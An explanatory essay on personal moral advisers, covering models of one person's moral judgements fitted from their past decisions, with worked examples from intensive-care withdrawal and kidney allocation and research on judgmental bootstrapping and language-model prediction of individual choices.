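# Personal moral advisers: modelling a person's moral judgements from their own past decisions

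## What a personal moral adviser is and how it learns from past decisions

A personal moral adviser is a computer system that models one person's moral judgements from a record of them and then advises that person. It is a special case of the artificial moral adviser, which Myers and Everett (2025), in *People expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian*, define as an AI system that helps people make ethical decisions by applying established theories, principles or guidelines. A personal adviser instead works from cases the user has judged, decisions they have made, or things they have written. Philosophers have discussed such systems since the 2010s, and medical researchers have built similar ones from the pooled choices of groups of doctors.

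Dr Maas, an invented doctor, has worked in intensive care for twelve years. Every month she decides whether some of her patients should stay on life support, stay on it for a trial week, or come off it, and the hospital's files hold several hundred of these decisions. Her new patient is a 70-year-old man who was very frail before he fell ill and has now been on a ventilator for three weeks. His daughter believes he would not accept the disability he probably faces. Dr Maas leans towards continuing treatment, but before she decides, she wants to know what her own past decisions imply for this man.

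### From record to advice

Someone first has to choose which cases to include. Dr Maas's files include decisions she took at four in the morning, decisions a colleague had almost made before her shift, and cases where the family left her little choice. Whether to include these is a moral question, because the model will use every case as an example of her judgement. The alternative is to ask her about invented patients instead. Thoral, de Metz and colleagues (2026), in *Behaviour artificial intelligence technology to support the decision-making process*, did this for the same decision with 36 doctors from two Amsterdam hospitals, whom they modelled as a group. Doctors and specialists in choice modelling met several times to list the criteria that matter. The team removed combinations that make no medical sense, and software used the rest to create 25 invented patients for each doctor to judge.

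The next step is to describe each case. The Amsterdam team began with short narratives and, after feedback from the doctors, replaced them with forms listing twelve criteria, including age, frailty, expected damage to heart and lungs, and what the patient or family would find acceptable. A form like this makes the arithmetic possible, but a consideration that isn't on the form cannot be given a weight. A modeller could instead give a language model the case notes as text, which keeps more of the case but makes it hard to tell which details affected the output.

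Fitting the model means finding the weights that best reproduce the recorded choices. For a plain choice between withdrawing and continuing, the usual logistic model multiplies each feature of the case by its weight, adds the results to a constant, and turns the total score u into a probability:

P(withdraw) = 1 / (1 + e^(−u))

Suppose the fit gives Dr Maas a constant of −4. Each step of age adds 1 to the score (ages 40, 55, 70 and 85 count as 0, 1, 2 and 3), and each step of frailty adds 0.5. The score rises by 2 if the patient would probably reject life with the expected disability. The new patient is on step 2 for both age and frailty, so his score is −4 + 2 + 1 + 2 = 1, and the predicted probability that she withdraws is 73 per cent. If the daughter had thought he could live with the disability, the score would be −1 and the probability 27 per cent.

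One doctor's decisions provide little data for a model. The Amsterdam model covers three options and contains 26 numbers. These are a weight for each of twelve criteria in each of two comparisons, plus two constants. The team estimated them from 900 choices. Dr Maas, answering 25 cases, would supply fewer answers than there are numbers to estimate, so a model of her alone needs many more cases or far fewer criteria. The formula will also produce a percentage for any patient, even one unlike anyone in her record. The modeller can check how well the percentages match her actual decisions only by testing them on held-out cases, which are not used to fit the model.

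### Four forms of advice

The system can show her the 73 per cent figure as a prediction, without turning it into advice, and leave the decision to her. Thoral and colleagues took a similar approach, with a screen that shows what percentage of colleagues would probably take each option. They preferred this to recommending a course of action, partly because a model of a group may reinforce the majority's opinion.

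To give a warning, the system also needs to know the choice Dr Maas is about to make, so that it can warn when that choice differs from the prediction. *Ethical Issues with Artificial Ethics Assistants* (O'Neill, Klincewicz and Kemmer, 2022) describes a related check, in which the user forms a tentative judgement and the system assesses whether it fits the user's deeper values and other commitments. The designer has to decide how large a difference should trigger the warning. If the 73 per cent is accurate, Dr Maas would continue treatment in about one such case in four, so a warning at that level would often appear when nothing was wrong.

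The system can also ask her why the family's view, which weighed heavily in her earlier cases, weighs less here. The "Socratic" advisers that Lara and Deckers proposed work this way. *Rage against the authority machines* describes them as working without a predefined set of values and helping users notice loose concepts, logical inconsistencies and biases in their own reasoning.

A recommendation to withdraw assumes that Dr Maas ought to decide as she has before, which no record of her decisions can establish. It may also leave her without reasons for acting. O'Neill and colleagues point out that a user who acts only because the system recommended it will be no better at reasoning through the next case. The weights do not supply those reasons, since they show how much age counted in her choices but not why it should.

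### What each kind of record leaves out

Invented cases let the modeller vary each feature independently and present the same case twice. But they leave out much of what influences decisions on a real ward. Thoral and colleagues list staffing, bed shortages, earlier family meetings, religious beliefs and experience of litigation among the influences their cases omit. Each case also describes a single moment, whereas doctors reassess a real patient day after day. And a wrong answer to an invented case harms no patient, so the doctor has less at stake.

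Real decisions carry real stakes, but their records often omit the considerations behind them. The Amsterdam team rejected historical intensive care data partly because the available datasets do not contain the factors doctors use to decide. A file may also credit Dr Maas with a decision that was largely made in a team meeting and a family conference. She probably still influenced it. According to *What’s behind the white coat*, patients' characteristics and preferences do not explain most of the variation in the intensity of critical care between regions and centres, and preliminary evidence points to the physician's characteristics and personal beliefs. A patient would want some of that influence removed.

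Writings (reflections, letters, posts, transcripts of conversations about dilemmas) can contain reasons, which bare choices do not. But people write for an audience and when they have time, and their writings leave out their conduct. O'Neill and colleagues' running example is a diner called Flora, who might conclude that she ought to be a vegetarian and still order the roast beef. A model would need both her writings and a record of her meals to learn that she eats meat despite believing she shouldn't.

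### Declared values and inferred values

The best-known philosophical design hardly uses a record of past decisions. In *The Artificial Moral Advisor*, Giubilini and Savulescu (2017) proposed software that finds the option that best meets the values its users declare. It would tell someone who cares about animal welfare which eggs to buy, or someone who cares about the environment which bin takes an empty cup. The design is based on the philosopher Roderick Firth's "ideal observer", an imaginary judge who knows every non-moral fact, has no stake and no passions, and judges consistently. Giubilini and Savulescu keep the impartiality and consistency but drop the claim to speak for everyone, so the software tells users only what they ought to do given their own principles. It could also rank the other options by how far they comply with those principles. Moral experts would set filters to block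 some advice altogether, such as advice about killing people, though that filter would need careful drafting before it was used in intensive care.

Dr Maas would have to enter her values and some indication of how they trade off against one another, and she may not know. Giubilini and Savulescu recognised that many people have no moral theory they could state, and suggested that the software might ask them what they think is right in various circumstances, store the answers and work out rules for later use. Software that did this would already be learning from a record of cases.

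Etzioni and Etzioni (2017) had gone further in *Incorporating Ethics into Artificial Intelligence*, proposing an "ethics bot" that would infer a person's values from thousands of items of information about what they had done. For example, it would infer a concern for the environment from recycled paper, a Prius and donations to an environmental group, and then instruct the person's driverless car to refuel accordingly. They confined the idea to choices that the law leaves open.

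The psychologists Liu, Moore and colleagues (2022), in *Artificial Moral Advisors*, objected that Giubilini and Savulescu's adviser assumes people have stable values, when their moral judgements shift with framing, experience and context. This is a reason to learn a person's values from their past decisions, but also a reason for caution, because they argued that some of this variation is useful and an adviser should not remove it. Giubilini, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024), including Savulescu, criticised the earlier design's static inputs in *Know Thyself, Improve Thyself* and proposed a language model that infers a user's changing values from writings and past behaviour.

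In 2025 Myers and Everett still called fully fledged moral advisers a theoretical possibility, and they doubted that personalised advisers would fit the way developers would build such systems. Researchers have since begun building moral advisers, and *Implementing a Cognitively Grounded Artificial Moral Advisor* (2026) presents one made of several language models.

Inferring users' values instead of asking users to declare them has a drawback that better software will not remove. An inferred value fits what the user did, but the user may not be willing to own it, as they would a value they had declared. If Dr Maas withdrew treatment sooner whenever the unit was full, a good model of her decisions will give weight to whether the unit is full, and she might be appalled to see that.

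### Three senses of consistency

Consistency means judging relevantly similar cases alike, and people who want an adviser often want more of it. Over time, it means giving the same case the same verdict on different occasions. Unwanted variation between those verdicts is called noise. In *Impact of advance directives on the variability between intensivists* (Smirdec, Jourdain and colleagues, 2020), 123 French intensive care doctors answered ten questions about life-sustaining treatment for each of eight patients. At least two weeks later they answered the same questions again, this time after also reading each patient's written wishes. The doctors' two sets of answers agreed only weakly to moderately, with correlations between 0.22 and 0.56 depending on the patient, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Some of the changes were presumably responses to the patients' wishes, and changing a verdict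 for that reason is not inconsistent.

Consistency across like cases means treating different patients alike when they match in every relevant respect. The model's list of features determines which respects count as relevant, and it is set before the model is fitted. If the list omits housing, the model will treat two men the same even if one has a home to return to and the other doesn't.

A person is consistent with their principles when their verdicts match the general commitments they profess. A doctor can decide similar cases the same way every time and still fail at this. Block and Nordenskjöld Syrous (2020), in *Physician-related variability in end-of-life decisions*, interviewed 19 intensive care specialists in Sweden, several of whom thought that patients on the margins of society, especially drug users, could be at risk of decisions to limit life support. A doctor who was always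 readier to limit life support for drug users would show no scatter in her decisions, and a model would predict them very well. But she would be breaking the principle of equal treatment, which she would probably profess if asked. An adviser that checks only for departures from her record would never flag this bias.

Giubilini and Savulescu use the word in yet another sense, to mean that their adviser returns the same answer whenever the criteria, the relevant facts and the kind of request are the same. Any fixed formula has this property, even one with a bad weight in it.

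### Reflective equilibrium and the standing of a past judgement

When a person's verdict conflicts with a principle she holds, she has to revise one of them. The dominant method in moral philosophy for deciding which is reflective equilibrium, which John Rawls made famous in 1971. A person starts from her considered judgements, the ones she still endorses after reflection, with adequate information and time. She looks for principles that would account for them, and where the two conflict she revises either side until they fit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* distinguishes a narrow version of the method from a wide one. The narrow version matches principles to the initial judgements and allows only small corrections. The wide version also considers rival principles, the arguments for and against them, and background theories, and it leaves every judgement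 open to revision. If Dr Maas finds that age weighs heavily in her decisions, but she believes it should matter only through its effect on recovery, she can change either her practice or her principle, and the method does not determine in advance which.

Twenty years earlier Rawls had described something close to a fitted model. In *Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics* (1951) he called a set of principles an "explication" if a person who applied them consistently would reach the same verdicts as competent judges, case by case. Principles that passed this test had a presumption in their favour, but Rawls strictly limited which verdicts could be used. The judge must have nothing to gain or fear from the outcome, must have looked into the facts and heard all sides, and must feel certain of the verdict. The case must be real, which excludes judgements about invented patients. Competent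 judges must also reach the same verdict on similar cases, because Rawls thought it unreasonable to trust a judgement on which competent people disagree.

A model of Dr Maas reproduces one person's judgements, so that presumption does not apply to it. Her colleagues may well disagree with her. In the first round of the French study, the correlation between doctors' judgements was only 0.42.

Her past judgements are therefore evidence of what she thinks, and better evidence when she made them rested, informed and free of outside pressure. They do not prove that she was right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a person can have the ability, opportunity and desire to judge well and still be confidently and grossly wrong. The philosopher Richard Brandt raised this objection to the whole method, arguing that nobody had given a reason to think that firmly held moral beliefs are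 credible. Defenders reply that the justification comes from the process of revision, not from the starting points, which Rawls called only provisional. The reply seems sound, but it protects an adviser's user only if the judgements are actually revised. O'Neill and colleagues observe that if someone's core values are badly mistaken, closer alignment with them may make matters worse.

Giubilini and Savulescu hoped that surprising advice would prompt people to revise their moral views. A convinced utilitarian whose adviser tells her to give away half her income might settle on a third, or might decide that she is not a utilitarian after all. Dr Maas is in a similar position when the screen shows 73 per cent for withdrawing and she still wants to continue. Her current inclination may be mistaken, her earlier decisions may have been mistaken, or this patient may differ in a way the form doesn't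 record. If she looks into the disagreement, she learns something in any of these cases. If she simply defers, the new decision is added to her record, the model assigns a slightly higher probability to the same choice next time, and an old habit begins to look like a conviction. This entrenchment can happen even if the model makes no errors.

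## Statistical copies of clinical psychologists and why they beat the originals

When Dr Maas's judgement differs from the prediction of a model of her past decisions, she has some reason to prefer the prediction. Since the 1960s, researchers have found that a simple formula fitted to an expert's judgements often predicts outcomes better than the expert does. They call the method judgmental bootstrapping, though "modelling the judge" is plainer and avoids confusion with the statistical technique called bootstrapping.

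An early version came from factory management. Bowman's *Consistency and Optimality in Managerial Decision Making* (1963) took the coefficients of its rules for scheduling production and staff from managers' own past decisions instead of calculating them from costs. Kunreuther's *Extensions of Bowman's Theory on Managerial Decision-Making* (1969) summed up the theory as the claim that a manager decides well on average but may vary a great deal around that average. If so, a rule that captures the average should do better than the manager.

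### Goldberg's 29 psychologists

The psychologist Lewis Goldberg wanted to improve expert predictions where nobody has good records of the outcomes. One of his examples was a psychologist at a suicide prevention centre, who rates each caller's risk and only occasionally learns what the caller did. To test the method, he needed a task with known answers, so Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, used the test profiles of 861 psychiatric patients whom seven American hospitals and clinics had diagnosed as clearly psychotic (out of touch with reality) or clearly neurotic (disturbed but in touch with it). Each profile consisted of 11 scores from a personality questionnaire, the MMPI. Twenty-nine clinical psychologists rated each patient from the profiles alone, on an 11-step scale from least to most psychotic.

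Goldberg fitted a linear regression to each psychologist's ratings, using a weighted sum of the 11 scores to predict them. He fitted these models without using the diagnoses, then correlated both the psychologist's ratings and the model's with the diagnoses.

The average psychologist's correlation was 0.28 and the average model's was 0.31. Twenty-five of the 29 models beat the psychologist they copied, mostly by a small margin. The best psychologist reached 0.39 and the best model 0.43. Even a regression fitted directly to the diagnoses reached only 0.46, so the profiles contained little more predictive information. The models' success is surprising even though the margins were small, because psychologists at the time believed that the most informative signs were patterns across several scores, which a weighted sum cannot represent.

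Goldberg also fitted the models to a tenth of the profiles, about 86, and compared each model with its psychologist on the rest. The models were still more accurate in 72 per cent of the comparisons. This matters for a personal adviser, which may have to learn from a similar number of past decisions.

Averaging the ratings of all 29 psychologists worked better than modelling a typical one. The averaged ratings reached 0.35, and a model of them did slightly worse, at 0.33, since averaging had already cancelled out most of the random variation in individual ratings. But averaging requires 29 people to rate every case, and the result no longer represents any one person's judgement.

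### Bias, noise and the lens model

Suppose a patient's true position on a rating scale is 7, and a psychologist who rates the same profile on four different days gives 6, 8, 8 and 10. Write t for the true value, x for a rating and m for the average rating, here 8. Each error x − t is the sum of (x − m) and (m − t). If we square the errors and average them, the cross term vanishes, because deviations from an average themselves average to zero. What remains is:

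mean squared error = (m − t)² + average of (x − m)²

The first term is the squared bias and the second is the noise. Here the bias is 1 and the noise is 2, which makes 3. A copy that gave this patient an 8 every time would cut the error from 3 to 1, and it would also be one point too high every time. ("Bias" in this formula means any steady distance from the right answer, whatever its cause.)

A real copy is cruder, because a weighted sum will not reproduce the judge's average for every patient. The lens model, which takes its name from the psychologist Egon Brunswik's picture of a person seeing the world through a set of cues, allows for this. It uses two regressions on the same cues, one fitted to the outcomes and one to the judge's ratings:

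r = G·Re·Rs + C·√(1−Re²)·√(1−Rs²)

- r is the judge's accuracy, the correlation between ratings and outcomes.
- G is the correlation between the predictions of the two regressions. It is high when the judge weights the cues much as the outcome does.
- Re is the correlation between the outcomes and the regression fitted to them, so it measures how predictable the outcome is from a weighted sum of the cues.
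- Rs is the correlation between the judge's ratings and the regression fitted to those ratings. Researchers call it consistency, but it also falls when the judge makes deliberate exceptions.
- C is the correlation between what the two regressions leave unexplained. It is positive when the judge's departures from their own formula tend to be right.

Replacing the judge with the model sets Rs to 1 and removes the second term, which leaves G·Re. With G = 0.9, Re = 0.7, Rs = 0.8 and C = 0, the judge scores 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.50 and the model scores 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63. C would have to reach about 0.29 for the judge to match the model, but in Goldberg's data it averaged only 0.08. Perfect consistency raised the typical model's score by about 0.07, while losing the psychologist's valid exceptions lowered it by nearly 0.05.

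These scores are correlations, so they don't detect a uniform bias. If a psychologist rated every patient two points too psychotic, r would be the same as without that error.

Later reviews mostly agree with Goldberg. Camerer (1981), in *General Conditions for the Success of Bootstrapping Models*, concluded that modelling improves judgements slightly under almost any realistic conditions. Armstrong (2001), in *Judgmental Bootstrapping*, found that the model won eight of 11 comparisons, tied two and lost one. Karelaia and Hogarth (2007), in *Determinants of linear judgment*, a working paper that preceded their 2008 article, found that judges averaged 0.55 and their models 0.64 across 259 task settings. Hardy, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving out-of-population prediction*, asked 1,440 people online to estimate monthly high temperatures in cities around the world. Models trained on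 the estimates improved accuracy, especially for cities in the southern hemisphere, where the seasons are reversed.

The model's advantage over the person it copies shrinks with expertise. Karelaia and Hogarth found an average C of 0.17 for experts and 0.03 for novices, which suggests that experts know things their formulas leave out. *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models* (Kaufmann and Wittmann, 2016) reviewed 52 tasks and found that the model's average gain in correlation was 0.12 over novices but 0.03 over experts, and zero in medical tasks. Dr Maas, who has twelve years' experience in intensive care, is the kind of judge who has least to gain from such a model.

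### Random weights do as well

Robyn Dawes, a colleague of Goldberg's, found the same effect in graduate admissions. His 1971 study, described in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), used a test score, undergraduate grades and the selectivity of each student's college to predict how the psychology faculty at the University of Oregon would rate 111 students some years after admitting them. He explained the result much as Goldberg had, saying that experts apply sound principles poorly because of headaches, boredom or an unusually strong previous applicant, while a model extracts the principles.

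A year later, in *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor*, Dawes (1972) withdrew the explanation, writing "I was wrong". The paper reports a test in which an assistant generated 10,000 formulas with random weights for each data set. The only constraint was that each weight had to point the right way, so that better grades, say, always counted in an applicant's favour. The table gives average correlations with the outcome.

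| Judges and task | Judge | Model of judge | Random weights | Equal weights | Weights fitted to outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldberg's psychologists, diagnosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Illinois students, predicting grades | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Oregon students, predicting grades | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Oregon admissions committee, later faculty ratings | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |

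The committee's 0.19 is uncertain because only 23 of the 111 students had committee ratings that Dawes could compare. Still, random weights matched or beat the copied ones in all three student groups and came within 0.01 of them in Goldberg's data. The experts contributed knowledge of which features matter and in which direction, but their exact weights added little.

Yu and Kuncel (2020), in *Pushing the Limits for Judgmental Consistency*, repeated the test with 847 candidates for management jobs, whom psychologists had rated on seven dimensions and then overall. In three data sets, the psychologists' overall ratings correlated 0.17, 0.16 and 0.13 with later job performance. Random weights that stayed the same for every candidate gave average correlations of 0.18, 0.34 and 0.24. Random weights that changed with each candidate gave averages of 0.09, 0.16 and 0.12, so in the second and third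 data sets the psychologists did about as well as these changing weights.

A copy that outperforms its original therefore doesn't prove that the original weighed things wisely. The weights also matter less for prediction than they would for ethics. Dawes gave an example with four unrelated predictors, where one formula doubles the weight of two predictors and another doubles the weight of the other two. Their scores correlate 0.80, which is close enough for many forecasts. But if the scores follow a bell curve, the formulas will rank about one pair of people in five in opposite orders. If two patients need the same intensive care bed, the choice of formula could then determine who gets it.

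### Does the argument carry over to ethics?

In all of these studies, somebody could look up the right answer. Dr Maas may learn whether her patient survived and how disabled he was, but neither fact settles whether she ought to have continued treatment. Without a right answer to compare her decisions with, r, G, Re and C have no values, and she can calculate only Rs from her record.

Goldberg intended the method for cases without outcome data, and Camerer thought that one could apply it "blindly" where the outcome is missing or vague. However, whether a caller to the suicide centre dies is a fact even if the psychologist never learns it, and researchers can check the method on similar tasks where they know the outcome. Nobody has a set of moral cases with agreed answers on which to run that check. The gain also depends on the judge being right more often than chance, because if G is negative,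 a perfectly consistent copy will be wrong more reliably than the judge was.

The closest evidence, though none of it tests moral judgement, comes from tasks in which the correct answer was another person's opinion. Kaufmann and Wittmann had only four of these. The average gain from using the models was 0.03, with a confidence interval from −0.19 to 0.25, so the models may have helped or harmed. They did better by 0.08 than 13 physicians who rated the severity of heart failure, with another physician's judgement as the answer. They did worse by 0.05 than 40 general practitioners who decided whether to prescribe antidepressants, with the answer supplied by a guideline expert.

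The copy keeps the judge's biases. Goldberg quotes a warning from Cronbach and Gleser that if judges share a misconception about some piece of information, a model of them will also weight it wrongly. Leaving the feature that triggers a bias off the form helps only if it is unrelated to the features that remain. Suppose Dr Maas limits life support more readily for drug users, and her form lists liver disease but not drug use. Because the two often occur together, the regression will include part of her bias in the weight for liver disease. The copy will then be more likely to recommend limiting life support for patients with liver disease, even those who have never taken drugs. Its advice may also strengthen the bias in her later decisions.

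The copy also loses the exceptions she was right to make. Psychologists call the facts behind them "broken-leg" cues, after the example of a formula that predicts a man will go to the cinema tonight when he has just broken his leg. Yu and Kuncel accept that experts notice such facts, but argue that the occasions are rare and that people see exceptions where there are none, so the formula is more accurate over many cases. That argument relies on counting hits and misses. Suppose Dr Maas once continued treatment for three days so that a patient's son could fly home, and her form has no entry for absent relatives. In the regression, this counts as scatter, just like a decision she made differently because she was tired. In forecasting, C shows whether such departures tend to be right, but ethics has no C. Even if the formula did better on average, that would not console the patient whose exception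 it missed.

Defenders of the copy can reply that reducing noise helps even when nobody knows the right answer. In the decomposition above, the right answer, t, appears only in the bias term, so an adviser that removes the scatter from a set of ratings without changing their average lowers the error by the same amount whatever t is. People's moral answers do shift when they face the same case again, so there is scatter to remove. Fairness is another reason to reduce noise. Yu and Kuncel observe that an inconsistent judge no longer compares the options by the same criteria, and a patient who loses treatment because his doctor slept badly has a complaint that does not depend on any theory of when treatment should stop.

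The mathematical part of this reply holds for ratings on a scale but not for yes-or-no decisions. Suppose that Dr Maas, faced with the same man on a hundred different days, would withdraw treatment on 73 of them. An adviser that made her consistent would have her withdraw it on all hundred. That would cut her errors from 27 to none if withdrawing is right, but raise them from 73 to a hundred if continuing is right. Consistency here shifts her average as well as removing the scatter, and nobody knows whether that is an improvement because nobody knows which decision is right.

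The fairness argument still holds, but it doesn't justify basing a personal adviser on Dr Maas's own weights, because a formula with random weights or a hospital rule would also treat like cases alike. Using her weights could be justified if she would endorse them as her considered judgement, and she can find that out only by looking at them.

Yu and Kuncel suggest showing judges the estimated weights they give to each cue, so that they understand their own policy better. Karelaia and Hogarth found no evidence that this makes people's judgements more accurate. Information about how the cues really relate to the outcome did help, but there is no agreed equivalent in ethics.

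## Modelling one person's choices about who gets a kidney

People's moral weights must be estimated before they can inspect them. A research programme at Duke University and Carnegie Mellon University has estimated the weights people use when deciding which of two patients should receive a kidney when only one is available. Its members include the philosopher Walter Sinnott-Armstrong and the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer. The participants were members of the public who signed up online, not clinicians, and the patients were fictional.

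The programme began by modelling the public's moral views, not by giving personal advice. In a kidney exchange, patients whose willing donors are incompatible with them swap donors, and software searches for the set of swaps that allows the most transplants. Sometimes several sets tie. In *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values* (2020), Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues proposed breaking these ties according to the public's moral views. They first asked 100 people which facts about a patient ought to count, and the most common answers were age, health-related behaviour such as drinking, and general health. Another 289 people then compared eight patient profiles in all 28 possible pairs, and the team pooled their answers into one score per profile.

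In simulations, breaking ties by these scores left the share of patients who found a match at about 62 per cent. But healthy 30-year-olds who rarely drank now found one nearly twice as often as 70-year-old heavy drinkers with skin cancer in remission. The results barely changed when the team replaced the scores with evenly spaced numbers in the same order, much as Dawes would have predicted. Freedman and colleagues called the work a proof of concept and did not recommend using their weights in a real exchange.

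Pooling assumes that one set of scores can represent everyone. *Aligning with Heterogeneous Preferences for Kidney Exchange* (2020) objected that answers in this survey varied greatly from person to person. An exchange still needs a common policy, but a personal adviser doesn't. Later studies in the programme fitted a separate model to each participant.

### The Bradley–Terry model

The programme's standard tool is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952 and treats every comparison as a contest between two players. Each patient has a positive score p, and the probability that a person picks patient A over patient B is A's share of the two scores:

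P(A over B) = p_A / (p_A + p_B)

Freedman and colleagues illustrate the model with three patients and 100 people's choices for each pair. Patient a beats b 63 times and c 72 times, and b beats c 58 times. If a's score is set at 1, the best fit gives b a score of 0.57 and c a score of 0.40. With these scores, the model predicts 64, 71 and 59 wins. It cannot match all three results exactly because it can adjust only two numbers, the scores of b and c.

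Scores for particular patients are no help with a new patient. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, therefore built each score from the patient's features. Suppose Dr Maas takes their survey. The modeller gives each feature a weight, which is the same whether the patient appears on the left or the right of the screen. As in her ventilator decisions, the weighted features add up to a total, here s for each patient, and the logistic formula turns the difference between the two totals into a probability:

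P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(s_A − s_B)))

This is the first formula with p equal to e^s.

Say her weights are 0.8 for each decade of life the transplant would add, 0.6 for each dependent child, and −0.3 for each alcoholic drink a day before diagnosis. Patient A would gain 20 years, has no children and didn't drink. Patient B would gain 10 years, has two children and had two drinks a day.

s_A = (0.8 × 2) + (0.6 × 0) − (0.3 × 0) = 1.6

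s_B = (0.8 × 1) + (0.6 × 2) − (0.3 × 2) = 1.4

The difference is 0.2, so the model gives a 55 per cent chance that she picks A. If B had not been a drinker, B's total would be 2.0, and the chance of picking A would fall to 40 per cent.

The formula assumes that a second child adds as much to the score as the first, and that each child adds the same amount regardless of the patient's other characteristics.

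### How well the individual models predict

Boerstler and colleagues showed each participant 60 pairs of patients a day, in up to ten sessions over two weeks. In the first study, the patient profiles listed life gained, child dependents, drinking and past serious crimes. In the second, they listed life gained, elderly dependents, years on the waiting list, expected working hours and obesity. The team analysed the 19 people in the first study and the 52 in the second who had made at least 300 choices. Models fitted to individual participants were on average 91 per cent accurate in the first study and 89 per cent accurate in the second.

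Those figures come from random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees, not from the Bradley–Terry model. The simpler formula seems to predict choices as well. In *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment*, Cousins, Keswani and colleagues (2025) reanalysed the same data, using 15 participants from the first study and 40 from the second. They fitted a range of models to 70 per cent of each person's choices and tested them on the rest. A logistic model that used only the differences between the two patients' features, which is the weighted formula above, predicted 90 per cent of choices in the first study and 89 per cent in the second. Their random forests predicted 86 and 85 per cent.

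Many of the pairs were easy to predict, which makes an accuracy of 90 per cent less impressive. Each of the four features in the first study had three possible values, and most pairs were drawn at random. If more years of life, more dependants, less drinking and fewer crimes all count in a patient's favour, then in 37 per cent of possible pairs one patient is better on at least one feature and worse on none. For three such pairs, which the team chose as uncontroversial, at least 99 per cent of answers favoured the same patient. A model can predict those answers without any information about the participant. If the individual models predicted every easy pair correctly, an overall accuracy of 91 per cent means about 86 per cent on the pairs that involved a trade-off. Some of the remaining errors may arise because participants answered inconsistently, which researchers can measure by repeating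 questions.

*Towards Stable Preferences for Stakeholder-aligned Machine Learning* (Sheraz, Skorburg and colleagues, 2024) used data from the Duke surveys to compare how well individual and group models predict a person's choices. It made six comparisons, using three types of model on two datasets. Individual models predicted better in five, by between 0.3 and 1.8 percentage points. The best group model did better in the sixth, with 90.9 per cent against 89.9. The paper concludes that individual models were consistently better, which is too strong for results this close.

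The comparison may also understate the value of personal data. Sheraz and colleagues' first dataset had 30 participants, and the features they list for it include each participant's city, state and time zone. If the group model used these features, it could partly tell participants apart, so it was not purely a group model.

### Twenty decisions in a prompt

Fitting weights takes hundreds of answers in these studies, and few people would answer that many questions to get advice. A language model might need far fewer answers because its training data included a great deal of moral argument. Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Who Gets the Kidney?*, tested this with the choices of 132 people from an earlier survey. Each person had judged 40 pairs of patients described by age, drinking and number of dependants. The researchers put 20 of one person's decisions into the prompt and asked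 the model to predict the other 20 as if it were that person. They also ran the test without the examples. For comparison, they fitted a decision tree and a small neural network to the same 20 decisions from each person.

The table gives the percentage of correct predictions. In the forced-choice version, people had to pick a patient, and in the other they could also choose to flip a coin.

| Model | Forced choice, no examples | Forced choice, 20 examples | Coin flip allowed, no examples | Coin flip allowed, 20 examples |
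|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 64.2 | 64.1 | 51.6 | 54.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 56.3 | 57.5 | 45.9 | 48.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 58.5 | 64.2 | 47.2 | 54.3 |
| GPT-4o | 60.5 | 57.2 | 47.5 | 44.5 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 53.5 | 51.0 | 40.6 | 42.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 56.2 | 58.0 | 44.5 | 47.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 59.9 | 54.4 | 48.2 | 43.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 59.9 | 61.0 | 46.6 | 47.4 |
| Decision tree | – | 76.6 | – | 71.1 |
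| Small neural network | – | 82.4 | – | 76.1 |

Guessing would score 50 per cent on forced choices. With the examples, four of the eight language models improved and four got worse. The neural network reached 82 per cent from the 20 decisions, so they contained enough information, but the language models failed to extract it. Those models all date from 2024 and 2025, and much stronger ones have replaced them, so the result applies to them and doesn't show a limit of the method. Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the newer models tested, gained the most from the examples.

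The same paper has some of the best evidence for personal models, although the study wasn't designed to provide it. In a separate experiment, the researchers pooled 30 choices from each of the 132 people, nearly 4,000 in all, trained models on them, and tested the models on each person's remaining ten. A small neural network scored 77 per cent, as did the best of four language models after fine-tuning (further training) on the pooled choices. The network had scored 82 per cent when fitted to just 20 of a single person's choices. The decision tree did no better with personal choices, scoring 77 per cent with them and 78 with pooled ones. The two experiments also held out different numbers of choices. Still, a personal model doesn't need a long record of choices when the question has three features and two answers.

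### Coin flips

A forced choice doesn't show whether the person had a preference. When Dickerson and colleagues offered a coin flip as a third option, people used it in most kinds of case, while the language models almost never did. Claude 3.5 Haiku chose it more often than the other models, but much less often than people. Rewording the option as "Both patients deserve the kidney" or "I need more information" made little difference.

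Fine-tuning on human answers made the language models choose the coin flip more often, but more than 60 per cent of their flips were in cases where the person had picked a patient, and they missed more than three-quarters of the cases where the person had flipped. Dickerson and colleagues argue that indecision can be a meaningful answer, a sign of unresolved conflict between values or of a need to think further. On that view, an adviser that gives a firm choice when its user was torn misrepresents her, even if she would have picked the same patient when pressed.

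Newer models do often leave the choice to chance, at least in one kind of case. Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce (2026), in *The Judgment-Consequence Gap*, tested 12 language models, seven of them both with and without extended reasoning. In each case, one patient had drunk heavily, taken drugs, smoked or eaten badly, and the other had no such history. People and models rated the first patient's responsibility for the behaviour almost identically, at 4.42 and 4.43 on a five-point scale. Most people gave the kidney to the less culpable patient, but the models mostly allocated it at random.

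Indecision probably doesn't explain the models' choice of random allocation, because they also rated it unfair to allocate the kidney based on past behaviour, and extended reasoning, if anything, made random allocation more common. Random allocation can be a firm moral position, but most of the people in the comparison did not hold it. An adviser built on one of these models would have to learn that its user disagrees with the model's default answer.

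### What people say about their choices

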